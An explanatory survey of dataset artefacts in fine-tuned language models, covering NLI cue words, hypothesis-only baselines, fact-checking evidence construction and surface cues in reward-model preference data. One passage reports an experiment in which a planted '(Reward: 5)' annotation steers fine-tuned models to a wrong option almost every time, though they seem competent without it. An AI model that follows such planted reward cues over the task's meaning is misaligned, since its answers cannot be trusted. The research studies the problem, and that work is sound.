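# Dataset artefacts in fine-tuned language models and oversensitivity to surface features

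## Pre-trained models, fine-tuning and the datasets involved

A dataset artefact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer only because of how people collected or wrote the data. For example, if the writers of a true-or-false dataset tended to put the word "not" in their false statements, "not" would predict "false" in that dataset, although plenty of true statements contain the word. A language model trained on the dataset can learn this link along with the intended task, or instead of it. It may then do well on a test but still change its answer when somebody alters an irrelevant detail, a fault researchers call oversensitivity.

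Most artefacts in the literature involve surface features, which are properties of a text that one can identify without understanding it, such as a particular word, the length, the format, or the number of words two sentences share. A surface feature that predicts a particular label in a given dataset is called a cue.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict pieces of a very large amount of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task.

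BERT, a model from Google, made this recipe standard for classification. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the network on a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design but dropped this second task and trained for longer on more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16.

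BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn a complete piece of text into vectors (lists of numbers). The vector at each position can draw on words to its left and right. In generative models, such as the GPT series, each position draws only on what came before, and the model learns to predict the next token, which is why it can write text. Much of the early work on artefacts used encoders with a few hundred million weights or fewer, while the generative models in recent experiments typically have several billion.

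To make a classifier out of BERT, Devlin and colleagues added a single output layer. BERT places a special marker in front of every input, and after the last layer of the network the marker's position holds a vector C of H numbers (768 in the smaller version), which serves as a summary of the whole input. The output layer is a table of weights with one row of H numbers for each of the K labels. Multiplying C by row k gives a score z_k for label k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

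p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With three labels, the new layer adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the 110 million already in the model. Fine-tuning changes all of these weights, old and new.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. For one example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. At p = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, at p = 0.7 it is 0.36, and at p = 0.1 it is 2.3. The loss depends only on p, so if a cue raises p, the loss falls exactly as much as it would if a correct reading of the text had raised p by the same amount.

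A generative model can be fine-tuned without adding a new layer. Developers write the task as text and train the model to produce the answer as text. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the answer. When the answer is one letter, this is the same as BERT's loss, except that p is computed over the whole vocabulary instead of three labels. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models of 7 to 9 billion weights this way on multiple-choice questions, with the letter of the correct option as the target.

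Updating billions of weights for every new task is expensive, and many developers, Jia and Wu among them, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pre-trained weights and trained only a small correction to them. If W₀ is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number. B starts out as all zeros, so the model begins exactly where pre-training left it. The correction has r(d + k) trainable weights, where W₀ has dk. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, figures that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, that comes to 65,536 trainable weights against 16.8 million, or 0.4%.

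Low-rank fine-tuning loses little accuracy. On MNLI, one of the datasets described below, Hu and colleagues got 87.5% from RoBERTa with 0.3 million trainable weights, against 87.6% for full fine-tuning of all 125 million. Evidence suggests that even such a small update can pick up accidental regularities. On a set of mathematics questions, Jia and Wu found that models came to depend on a planted cue about as strongly at rank 2 as at rank 32.

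### Natural language inference and the other datasets

A large share of the evidence on artefacts comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and these three hypotheses:

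| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Definitely true, given the premise |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Might be true |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Definitely false |

The labels reflect ordinary judgement rather than formal logic. Two dogs could in principle run through a field while other pets sat on a couch, so the label "contradiction" holds only because annotators assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues chose photo captions as premises partly to make that assumption natural.

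Six datasets recur in the research:

- SNLI is the corpus that Bowman and colleagues built: 570,152 sentence pairs, with captions as premises and hypotheses that paid online workers wrote to order, one for each label.
- MNLI extends the method to ten genres of written and spoken English, from telephone calls to travel guides. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs for it.
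- ANLI is an adversarial NLI dataset. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write hypotheses until they fooled a current model, retrained a stronger model on the results, and did this for three rounds.
- HANS is a test set of 30,000 NLI pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated from templates. Every hypothesis reuses words of its premise, which makes entailment look right even where it is wrong.
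- CivilComments holds nearly 2 million online comments with ratings of toxicity, that is, of whether a comment is rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. For 450,000 of them, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, also recorded which identity groups the comment mentions.
- ASAP, from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, is a set of 12,978 school essays on eight prompts. At least two human raters scored each essay, according to *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026).

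Each input in CivilComments and ASAP is a single text, whereas the other datasets use pairs. In ASAP, the answer is also a number on a scale, which ranges from 0–3 for some prompts to 0–60 for one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) lists average essay lengths of 150 to 650 words across prompts.

### Two rules that score the same

A small invented dataset shows why a good test score can leave the important question unanswered. It has ten examples, made by pairing each of five premises with two hypotheses, and uses only two labels for brevity.

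| Premise | Hypothesis with the label entailment | Hypothesis with the label contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| A dog runs through a field. | An animal is outdoors. | The dog is not moving. |
| A woman plays a guitar. | A person is making music. | The woman is not playing anything. |
| Two boys swim in a lake. | The boys are in the water. | The boys are not wet. |
| A man reads on a train. | Someone is reading. | The man is not on a train. |
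| A chef slices an onion. | A person is preparing food. | The chef is not cutting anything. |

The word "not" appears in every contradiction and in no entailment, so two different rules get all ten examples right. The meaning rule, which is the intended one, is to answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis cannot be true of the scene in the premise, and "entailment" otherwise. The "not" rule is to answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not", and "entailment" otherwise, regardless of the premise.

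If the same writers produced a test set in the same way, a new premise might be "A girl kicks a ball", with "Someone is kicking a ball" as the entailment and "The girl is not kicking anything" as the contradiction. Both rules get these right as well. Even with a million more pairs from writers with the same habit, both rules would still score 100%. Researchers call the "not" rule a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on a cue and scores well on the dataset but is not the intended rule.

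Distinguishing the meaning rule from the "not" rule requires examples from a writer with different habits. For the premise about the dog in the field, another writer might offer "The dog is asleep" as the contradiction and "The dog is not asleep" as the entailment. The meaning rule would still label both correctly, while the "not" rule would get both wrong.

Most sources fall somewhere between these extremes, and the arithmetic is simple. Let a be the share of contradictions that contain "not" and b the share of entailments that do. If the two labels are equally common, the accuracy of the "not" rule is

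½a + ½(1 − b)

The original writers used "not" in every contradiction and in no entailments (a = 1, b = 0), so the rule is 100% accurate on their examples. The same rule is 60% accurate on data where "not" appears in 30% of contradictions and 10% of entailments. Where the word is equally common under both labels, the rule is 50% accurate, which is no better than chance.

Real datasets contain cues as reliable as the invented one, though each covers fewer examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analysed NLI data in which every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labelled "contradiction".

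### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

A test is in-distribution if its examples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) expresses this using the joint probability of inputs X and labels Y. In distribution, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and out of distribution the two differ. Machine learning researchers usually set aside a random part of a dataset for testing, which gives an in-distribution test with the same artefacts as the training data. Du and colleagues, who surveyed work on models of BERT's generation, report that BERT's accuracy on language-understanding tasks fell by more than 20% on out-of-distribution test sets.

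Not every test that meets this broad definition will expose a shortcut. If the writers of the invented dataset turned from parks and lakes to offices and airports, P(X, Y) would change, but the "not" rule would still score 100% because the writers would have kept their habit. In MNLI, only five of the ten genres appear in the training data, and Williams and colleagues made separate test sets from the familiar genres ("matched") and the unfamiliar ones ("mismatched"). The larger BERT model scored 86.7% on the matched set and 85.9% on the mismatched one, so it was robust to the change of genre. But workers on the same platform wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, to nearly the same instructions, so cues that come from the workers' habits should be present in both sets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this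 with a classifier that never saw the premises, which did almost as well on the mismatched set as on the matched one. An out-of-distribution test is therefore useful for studying artefacts when it breaks the link between a particular cue and its label.

Even removing the cue may not be enough, because a trained model can use meaning when there is no cue and follow the cue when there is one. Jia and Wu produced such models by fine-tuning on data in which the annotation "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. Without the annotation, the models still answered 72–78% of commonsense questions correctly on average, which would reassure most developers. When the annotation appeared beside a wrong option, they chose that option 97–100% of the time.

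### A short chronology

In 2017 Jia and Liang, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, showed that adding one distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph could mislead systems that answered questions about it. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label for about two thirds of SNLI. HANS and ANLI, both from 2019, were the first in a series of test sets aimed at BERT and its successors. In 2025 *Learning the Wrong Lessons* returned to the problem in large generative models, examining spurious correlations between syntax and subject domain. In October 2026 Mai and Kaczér, in *ContextLift*, traced a form of misbehaviour in fine-tuned models to a spurious correlation in the training data, where one kind of context appeared only with bad answers. Jia and Wu's experiments date from November 2026.

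## Kinds of dataset artefact and how they get into the data

Unlike the invented dataset, where one word gives away every label, real datasets contain many weaker cues. Some are single words, while others depend on how many words two sentences share, how long a text is, which social group it mentions or who wrote it. Many cues come from workers who wrote sentences to order, some from software that assembled examples, and some from the way people behave online.

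### The partial-input baseline

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that sees only part of each input. In NLI this usually means the hypothesis without the premise, and the experiment has four steps:

1. Take the dataset's usual training and test sets and delete every premise, keeping the labels.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses.
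4. Compare that with the accuracy of always answering with the commonest label.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that predicting the label from one sentence is ill-defined. Whether "The man is asleep" contradicts a premise, for example, depends on the premise. So if the classifier clearly beats the figure from step 4, the hypotheses themselves must carry information about the labels. On the invented dataset, the classifier would score 100%.

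Two groups published this experiment on SNLI and MNLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

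These figures include lucky guesses. If a share c of the hypotheses contained a decisive cue, and the classifier guessed among three labels on the rest, its accuracy would be

c + (1 − c)/3

An accuracy of 67.0% then corresponds to decisive cues in about half of SNLI hypotheses, and 53.9% to decisive cues in about 31% of MNLI hypotheses. Few real cues are decisive, so probably more hypotheses than this contain some weaker cue.

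In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them to order | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (matched) | People wrote them to order | 55.5% | 35.5% |
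| SPR | Software converted another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Software converted another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Software converted another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
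| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |

SNLI, whose hypotheses people wrote on request, has by far the largest gain. But how the hypotheses were produced does not fully explain the gains, since SPR, which was generated by software, has a slightly larger gain than MNLI.

On SPR, a baseline can also succeed for a legitimate reason. The hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, and the network correctly judged "Experts were sentient" to be true and "The campaign was sentient" to be false. A reader can judge both without the premise, because experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat such real-world regularities as a different category of bias from accidents of word choice.

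The results on SNLI have held up with newer classifiers. For *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (December 2025), Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pre-trained encoder, twice on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis-only score is lower than those of 2018, even though the dataset is the same and fastText is a much simpler program. A baseline's score is therefore a lower bound on what the hypotheses reveal, and a better-suited classifier may find more.

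Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects spurious correlations. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model that reads both sentences could get the same examples right by understanding them. A successful baseline shows that a cue exists, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) puts it, but not whether a model with the full input uses it.

Other tasks besides NLI have this problem. In the Story Cloze task, a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Poliak and colleagues describe a classifier that achieved the best result of its time using only the writing style of the endings, without the story. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) reports that on some reading-comprehension datasets, models given only part of the input outperformed the best systems given all of it.

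### Words that give away the label

Negation is the best-known cue. A worker who has to write a false sentence can deny the caption, and Jaimes gives the example of "Nobody is in a pool" for the caption "A boy in a large pool". "Nobody is" always signals a contradiction in SNLI, but it occurs only 1,784 times in about 550,000 training pairs, or 0.3%. It therefore contributes little by itself to the baselines' scores, which depend on many cues combined.

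In MNLI the imbalance is clearest in how rarely entailments contain negation words. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a training set of 206,175 MNLI pairs, of which only 1,521 (fewer than 1%) are entailments with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

Workers also contradicted captions by writing that someone was asleep, and so could not be doing what the caption described. In SNLI, 86% of the hypotheses with "is sleeping" are contradictions, as are 85% of those with "a cat". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that cats appear in contradictions because SNLI has many pictures of dogs, and a worker who wants a false sentence about a dog can replace it with a cat.

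To write entailments, workers made the caption vaguer. If a dog is on a beach, an animal is outdoors, and if somebody plays a guitar, they play an instrument. Gururangan and colleagues found that "outdoors" was the word most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. In a smaller count, Poliak and colleagues found that 90% of the hypotheses containing "instrument" were entailments, though the word occurred only 20 times.

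A neutral hypothesis must be plausible but neither confirmed nor ruled out by the caption, and workers often wrote one by adding a detail or a motive. In the same count, 93% of the hypotheses containing "tall" were neutral. Jaimes cites a caption about a man doing tricks on a dirt bike, for which a worker wrote "The man is practicing for BMX". The caption does not give his reason, and he could be doing the tricks for fun.

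Some of these habits may come from the instructions. Bowman and colleagues showed their workers an example about two dogs. It contains "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words most strongly associated with entailment, and "to catch a stick", the kind of purpose clause that became typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That is plausible, but they did not compare these workers with a group that saw a different example, and people might generalise from "dog" to "animal" without prompting.

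A dataset made in another way gives better evidence that the writing process matters. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes a program that turns a question and an answer into a statement, which is entailed if the answer is correct and not entailed otherwise. Since no one has to invent false statements, there is less reason for words like "nobody" or "sleeping" to appear in them. In the data from questions about films, negation words did not indicate which statements were false, and length had little or no correlation with the label.

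### BERT and the argument test

Cue words also explain one of BERT's most surprising early results, on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants (unstated assumptions that connect the reason to the claim), and the system has to choose the warrant that makes the argument work. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

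*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on the 1,210 training examples of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. The best run reached 77%, three points below people without training in the task. Almost every earlier system had scored below 60%, and the items require knowledge that nobody had given the model, so Niven and Kao looked for cues in the dataset that could explain the result.

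Niven and Kao found that in 64% of the items only one of the two warrants contains "not", and that choosing this warrant is right 61% of the time. On the test set, however, this rule is right only 52% of the time, so "not" alone cannot account for BERT's score. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as "will not" also helped predict the correct warrant. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%.

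They then used the logic of the task to balance all the cues in the warrants at once. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant as the right answer. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant about search engines that all redirect to Google becomes the right one. Because every pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, a model that uses only the warrants gets one copy right and the other wrong, and so scores 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 50% on average on the balanced data and 53% in its best run.

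Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test is good evidence for this, at least for the BERT of 2019 and a very small training set. They also tried to account for all 77 points by adding up the contributions of cues. The warrants alone gave 71 points, adding the reasons gained four, and adding the claims gained two. This argument is weaker because each figure is the best of 20 runs and such gains don't necessarily add up.

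### Overlap, length and grammar

A quick way to write a true sentence about a caption is to leave out some of the caption's words. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses that use only words from the premise are entailments.

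Partial overlap is a weaker cue, but it covers more examples. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns and a program to count how often each pattern occurred with a label. Their sample was 5,000 MNLI pairs, divided equally among the three labels. Among pairs whose shared words amounted to more than half the length of the shorter sentence, 54% were entailments, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This overlap was present in 39% of all entailments in the sample.

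The same habits affect length, because omitting words shortens a hypothesis and adding a motive lengthens it. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Length is a weaker cue in MNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the variety of genres.

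Generating examples with software can also introduce artefacts, such as bad grammar. The dataset FN+ tests whether a model recognises paraphrases, and its makers generated hypotheses by replacing a word of the premise with a candidate paraphrase. A bad candidate often changed both the meaning and the grammar, as when "That is the way the system works" became "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the sentences. Among those their network had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed sentences were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. The network could apparently do well by using bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment.

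### Datasets that pass the baseline test

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can detect bad grammar in it, but not word overlap, which is a relation between the hypothesis and the premise. A dataset can therefore pass the hypothesis-only test and still contain strong cues. SICK is probably an example. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only network did no better on SICK than always guessing the most common label, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which word overlap and negation were highly predictive of SICK's labels.

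In the extreme case, the artefact is only in the relation between the parts of the input, and no part predicts the label on its own. Suppose that, under each label, half of the premises and half of the hypotheses in a dataset end with a full stop. In the entailments, either both sentences have one or neither does, and in the contradictions exactly one does. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier that sees only the premises or only the hypotheses scores 50%. A rule that only compares the final punctuation of the two sentences scores 100%.

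Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made this point with artificial datasets and also found such patterns in SNLI. In one group of examples, the hypotheses are about a crying boy. The hypothesis alone does not determine the label, because "A boy is crying" is an entailment for some premises and nearly the same sentence is a contradiction for others. But the contradictions have the word "camera" in the premise. People tend to smile at the camera, so a model could learn that "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis indicate a contradiction.

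This matters for judging newer datasets, whose makers often try to keep cues out from the start. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural knowledge with 2,160 pairs about eight Southeast Asian countries. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under strict rules. Hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words, and a contradiction could not simply add "not" or "no". The rules also banned "might" and "possibly" from neutral hypotheses and discouraged entailments that repeat the premise.

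The rules alone were not enough, so Chomphooyod and colleagues also discarded every pair that either a simple word-based classifier or a strong NLI model could label correctly. Only 492 of the first 23,712 pairs (2%) passed both filters. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite the rejected pairs and filtered them again, for four rounds in all. Native speakers then checked the results and changed 8.9% of the labels.

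In the hypothesis-only test, two 27-billion-weight models scored between 21% and 29%, compared with 77–88% when they saw both sentences. Chomphooyod and colleagues take a result below the 33.3% of random guessing as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. There are two reasons for caution:

- The models appear to have answered from a prompt, without training on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses. The baselines of 2018 found their cues by learning from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and a model without such training has no way to discover a habit peculiar to one dataset.
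- The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers for a label that are right with the share of that label's examples that it finds. A model that answered "neutral" every time would get an average F1 of about 17% on a balanced dataset. Scores in the twenties may only mean that the models, lacking a premise, mostly gave the same answer.

Other checks in the same work did find cues. One rule labels the pairs with the most overlap "entailment", those in the middle "contradiction" and those with the least "neutral". It scored 54% on the main part of the dataset, only three points less than before filtering. A similar rule based on length scored 39% on the main part but 54% on the harder part, partly because entailments are more common in the harder part. The longest hypotheses tend to be entailments, which is the opposite of the pattern in SNLI. Filtering weakened the cues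 the researchers had in mind, but some remained usable.

### Group names and individual writers

Artefacts also occur in text that nobody wrote for a dataset, such as the comments in CivilComments. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran their system on this dataset, six of the ten patterns it selected as signs of toxicity contained the names of groups, such as "muslim", "black" or a term for a sexual orientation. Together, these six patterns covered six of the eight identities on which researchers usually evaluate models with this dataset. The patterns probably come from the abuse itself, because people who attack a group usually name it. But people who defend the group, belong to it or report news about it usually name it too, so the name alone does not make a comment toxic.

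In toxicity data, it can also be hard to separate an artefact from the task. Ravuru and Srivastava tried a simpler method that ranks single words by their association with toxicity, and its top ten words were all insults. Unlike a group name, an insult is close to what the label is meant to capture, though it does not prove that a comment is toxic, since the commenter may be quoting it.

Some artefacts come from a single annotator. If a worker in an NLI project writes one hypothesis for each label, knowing who wrote a hypothesis does not help predict its label. But the worker may have a personal habit that does, such as describing someone as asleep whenever the label is contradiction. Suppose this worker wrote 10% of a dataset with three equally common labels. The habit would then appear in about 3% of the examples in a random test set, and a model that had learned it would label them correctly.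 It would not help the model on text written by other people.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used records of who wrote each example in MNLI and in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, to test models on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data. The models often generalised poorly to these examples. The usual random split hides this problem because it puts the same annotators' writing in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues recommended that test sets come from different annotators than training sets.

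### Claims and missing evidence in fact checking

A fact-checking model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. The claim corresponds to the hypothesis and can give away the label in the same way. In FEVER, a large dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, phrases such as "did not" are associated with refuted claims. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) summarises earlier work reporting that classifiers that see only the claim can solve part of FEVER and are competitive with some that read the evidence.

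Qiu and colleagues looked at the evidence, particularly for claims labelled "not enough information". Annotators can find and mark supporting evidence, but dataset makers have to construct examples of insufficient evidence. They can leave a placeholder where the evidence would be, insert an unrelated passage, or search for a passage that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it. All three get the same label, but a model can recognise a placeholder without reading the claim.

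To see what models learn from each option, Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, an encoder, on several versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The versions differed only in how the insufficient evidence was constructed. The researchers then tested the models on 54 difficult examples, in which the evidence was related to the claim but human annotators had confirmed that it was insufficient.

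| Insufficient evidence in training | Difficult examples recognised as insufficient |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% |
| Unrelated passage | 22% |
| Related passage from the cited document | 68% |
| Related passage found by word search | 69% |

The model trained on placeholders scored perfectly on new placeholders in all five training runs. On the difficult examples, it gave "not enough information" an average probability of only 1.3%, so it was far from choosing that answer. With 54 examples, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 6.6%, which is still very low.

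The same happened to a generative model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which handled the difficult examples well before any fine-tuning on the task. After low-rank fine-tuning on placeholders alone, it failed on them in every run, so the artefact destroyed an existing ability as well as inflating a score. Fine-tuning on a mixture of constructions avoided most of the damage.

### Preference data for reward models

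Artefacts can also occur in preference data, which has no conventional labels. Each prompt comes with a chosen response and one or more rejected ones. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons to score responses, then use its scores to train a generative model. If chosen responses share some surface feature, the reward model can learn to reward that feature.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied their system to RewardBench2, a human-preference benchmark for testing reward models, and analysed its six parts separately. They measured each cue with an odds ratio. This is the odds of an outcome when a feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no association. If responses with a feature are chosen three times for every rejection, and responses without it are chosen once for every two rejections, the odds ratio is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6.

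| Part | Feature | Outcome | Odds ratio | Share of cases with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% |
| Safety | Request for personal information, and a refusal phrase in the response | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
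| Factuality | Section headers in markdown, a formatting code | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 | 84% |

Ravuru and Srivastava describe the odds ratio of 161 as the peak for apologetic refusals, but the pattern behind it also requires the prompt to ask for personal information. Refusing such a request is often right, so much of the association may come from the task itself. The ratio is also unstable, because the data contain almost no exceptions and one or two more would reduce it sharply. The odds ratio of 25.5 for apologetic words alone is better evidence of an artefact, since a model can apologise without refusing and a good refusal does not need the word "sorry".

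Responses with headers and lists are rejected more often in one part of the benchmark and chosen more often in another, so a reward model that generally scores such formatting higher would do better on one part and worse on the other. Some cues are plainly accidents of which questions were included. In Ties, for example, responses that name a Hogwarts house from Harry Potter are chosen more often, with an odds ratio of 3.6.

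Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these cues, so their results apply only to the benchmark. In its Precise_IF subset, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed their statistical tests. This could mean that the subset has no cues or that it has cues the method could not express, and a failed partial-input baseline is ambiguous in the same way.

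## When a link between a feature and a label counts as spurious

In SNLI the word "cat" predicts contradiction, and in film reviews the word "amazing" predicts praise, but only the link with "cat" looks accidental. Researchers call a link between a feature and a label a spurious correlation when a model should not rely on it, but they disagree about which links are spurious. How they define the term determines which words a dataset maker tries to balance and which changes in a model's predictions count as errors.

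The broadest definitions are purely statistical. Ravuru and Srivastava treat any attribute A as an artefact if P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y), that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of some label. Both "amazing" and "cat" can meet this condition. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend a similar definition in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word should predict the label by itself in a language-understanding task.

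### Why no single word should predict the label

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a text comes from the way its parts combine, and each part alone reveals little about the whole.
2. Context can reverse what a word contributes. A reviewer can negate "amazing", use it sarcastically or use it in a metaphor.
3. A competent reader therefore does not decide that a review is positive from the word "amazing" alone.
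4. A model that does so has learned something other than how language works, such as how often reviewers use "amazing" in praise.
5. A dataset that is supposed to test understanding should not reward this knowledge, so every word in it should be equally common under every label.

Gardner and colleagues call a task with this last property a competency problem. Let x_i = 1 if word i is present, and let the label y be 0 or 1. The task is a competency problem if p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every word (or 1/K if there are K labels), so that only combinations of words give information about the label.

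Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a small example in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no word predicts the label on its own, but anyone who knows English can label all four phrases correctly.

Few people would dispute the first three steps, but the last is weaker. Readers do not rely on "amazing" alone, but it does not follow that the word should carry no information on average. Someone who could see only that one word of a review would be sensible to bet on praise. Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting the word is useful to a developer who just wants to sort film reviews accurately. Their definition applies to a different goal, finding out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. It is better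 read as a standard for tests of understanding than as a claim about how words occur in ordinary text.

### How a slight bias becomes a detectable artefact

Gardner and colleagues also describe a simple model of how people introduce bias into a balanced task. In this model, a person draws reviews from a balanced supply, in which half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever they draw a negative review containing "amazing", they discard it with probability r and draw again.

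Out of 200 draws that contain "amazing", 100 are positive and all of them stay. The other 100 are negative, and 100(1 − r) of them stay. The positive share among the reviews that remain is

100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 50% at r = 0, 53% at r = 0.1, 67% at r = 0.5 and 100% at r = 1. Gardner and colleagues do not believe that annotators really work this way, but use the model to represent the combined effect of priming, social bias and habits of wording. The model also suggests why hiring more annotators helps only partly, since this can cancel out personal habits but not a habit that everyone picked up from the same instructions.

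To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues test each word against the assumption that it is uninformative. Suppose a word occurs n times, and each occurrence has probability p₀ of coming with a given label. One occurrence then has a variance of p₀(1 − p₀). The count over n independent occurrences has n times that variance, and dividing the count by n to get a share divides the variance by n². The observed share p̂ therefore has a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), and the z-statistic expresses the distance between p̂ and p₀ in these units:

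z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Larger datasets have more detectable artefacts because of the n in this formula. With two labels and a rejection probability of only r = 0.1, the expected share is 52.6% instead of 50%. If the word occurs 1,000 times, the expected z is about 1.7, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences it is 5.3, and with 100,000 it is 16.6. More data from the same people does not remove the bias but makes it easier to distinguish from noise. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artefacts when they repeated their analysis on a random 24% of SNLI than they had found in the whole dataset.

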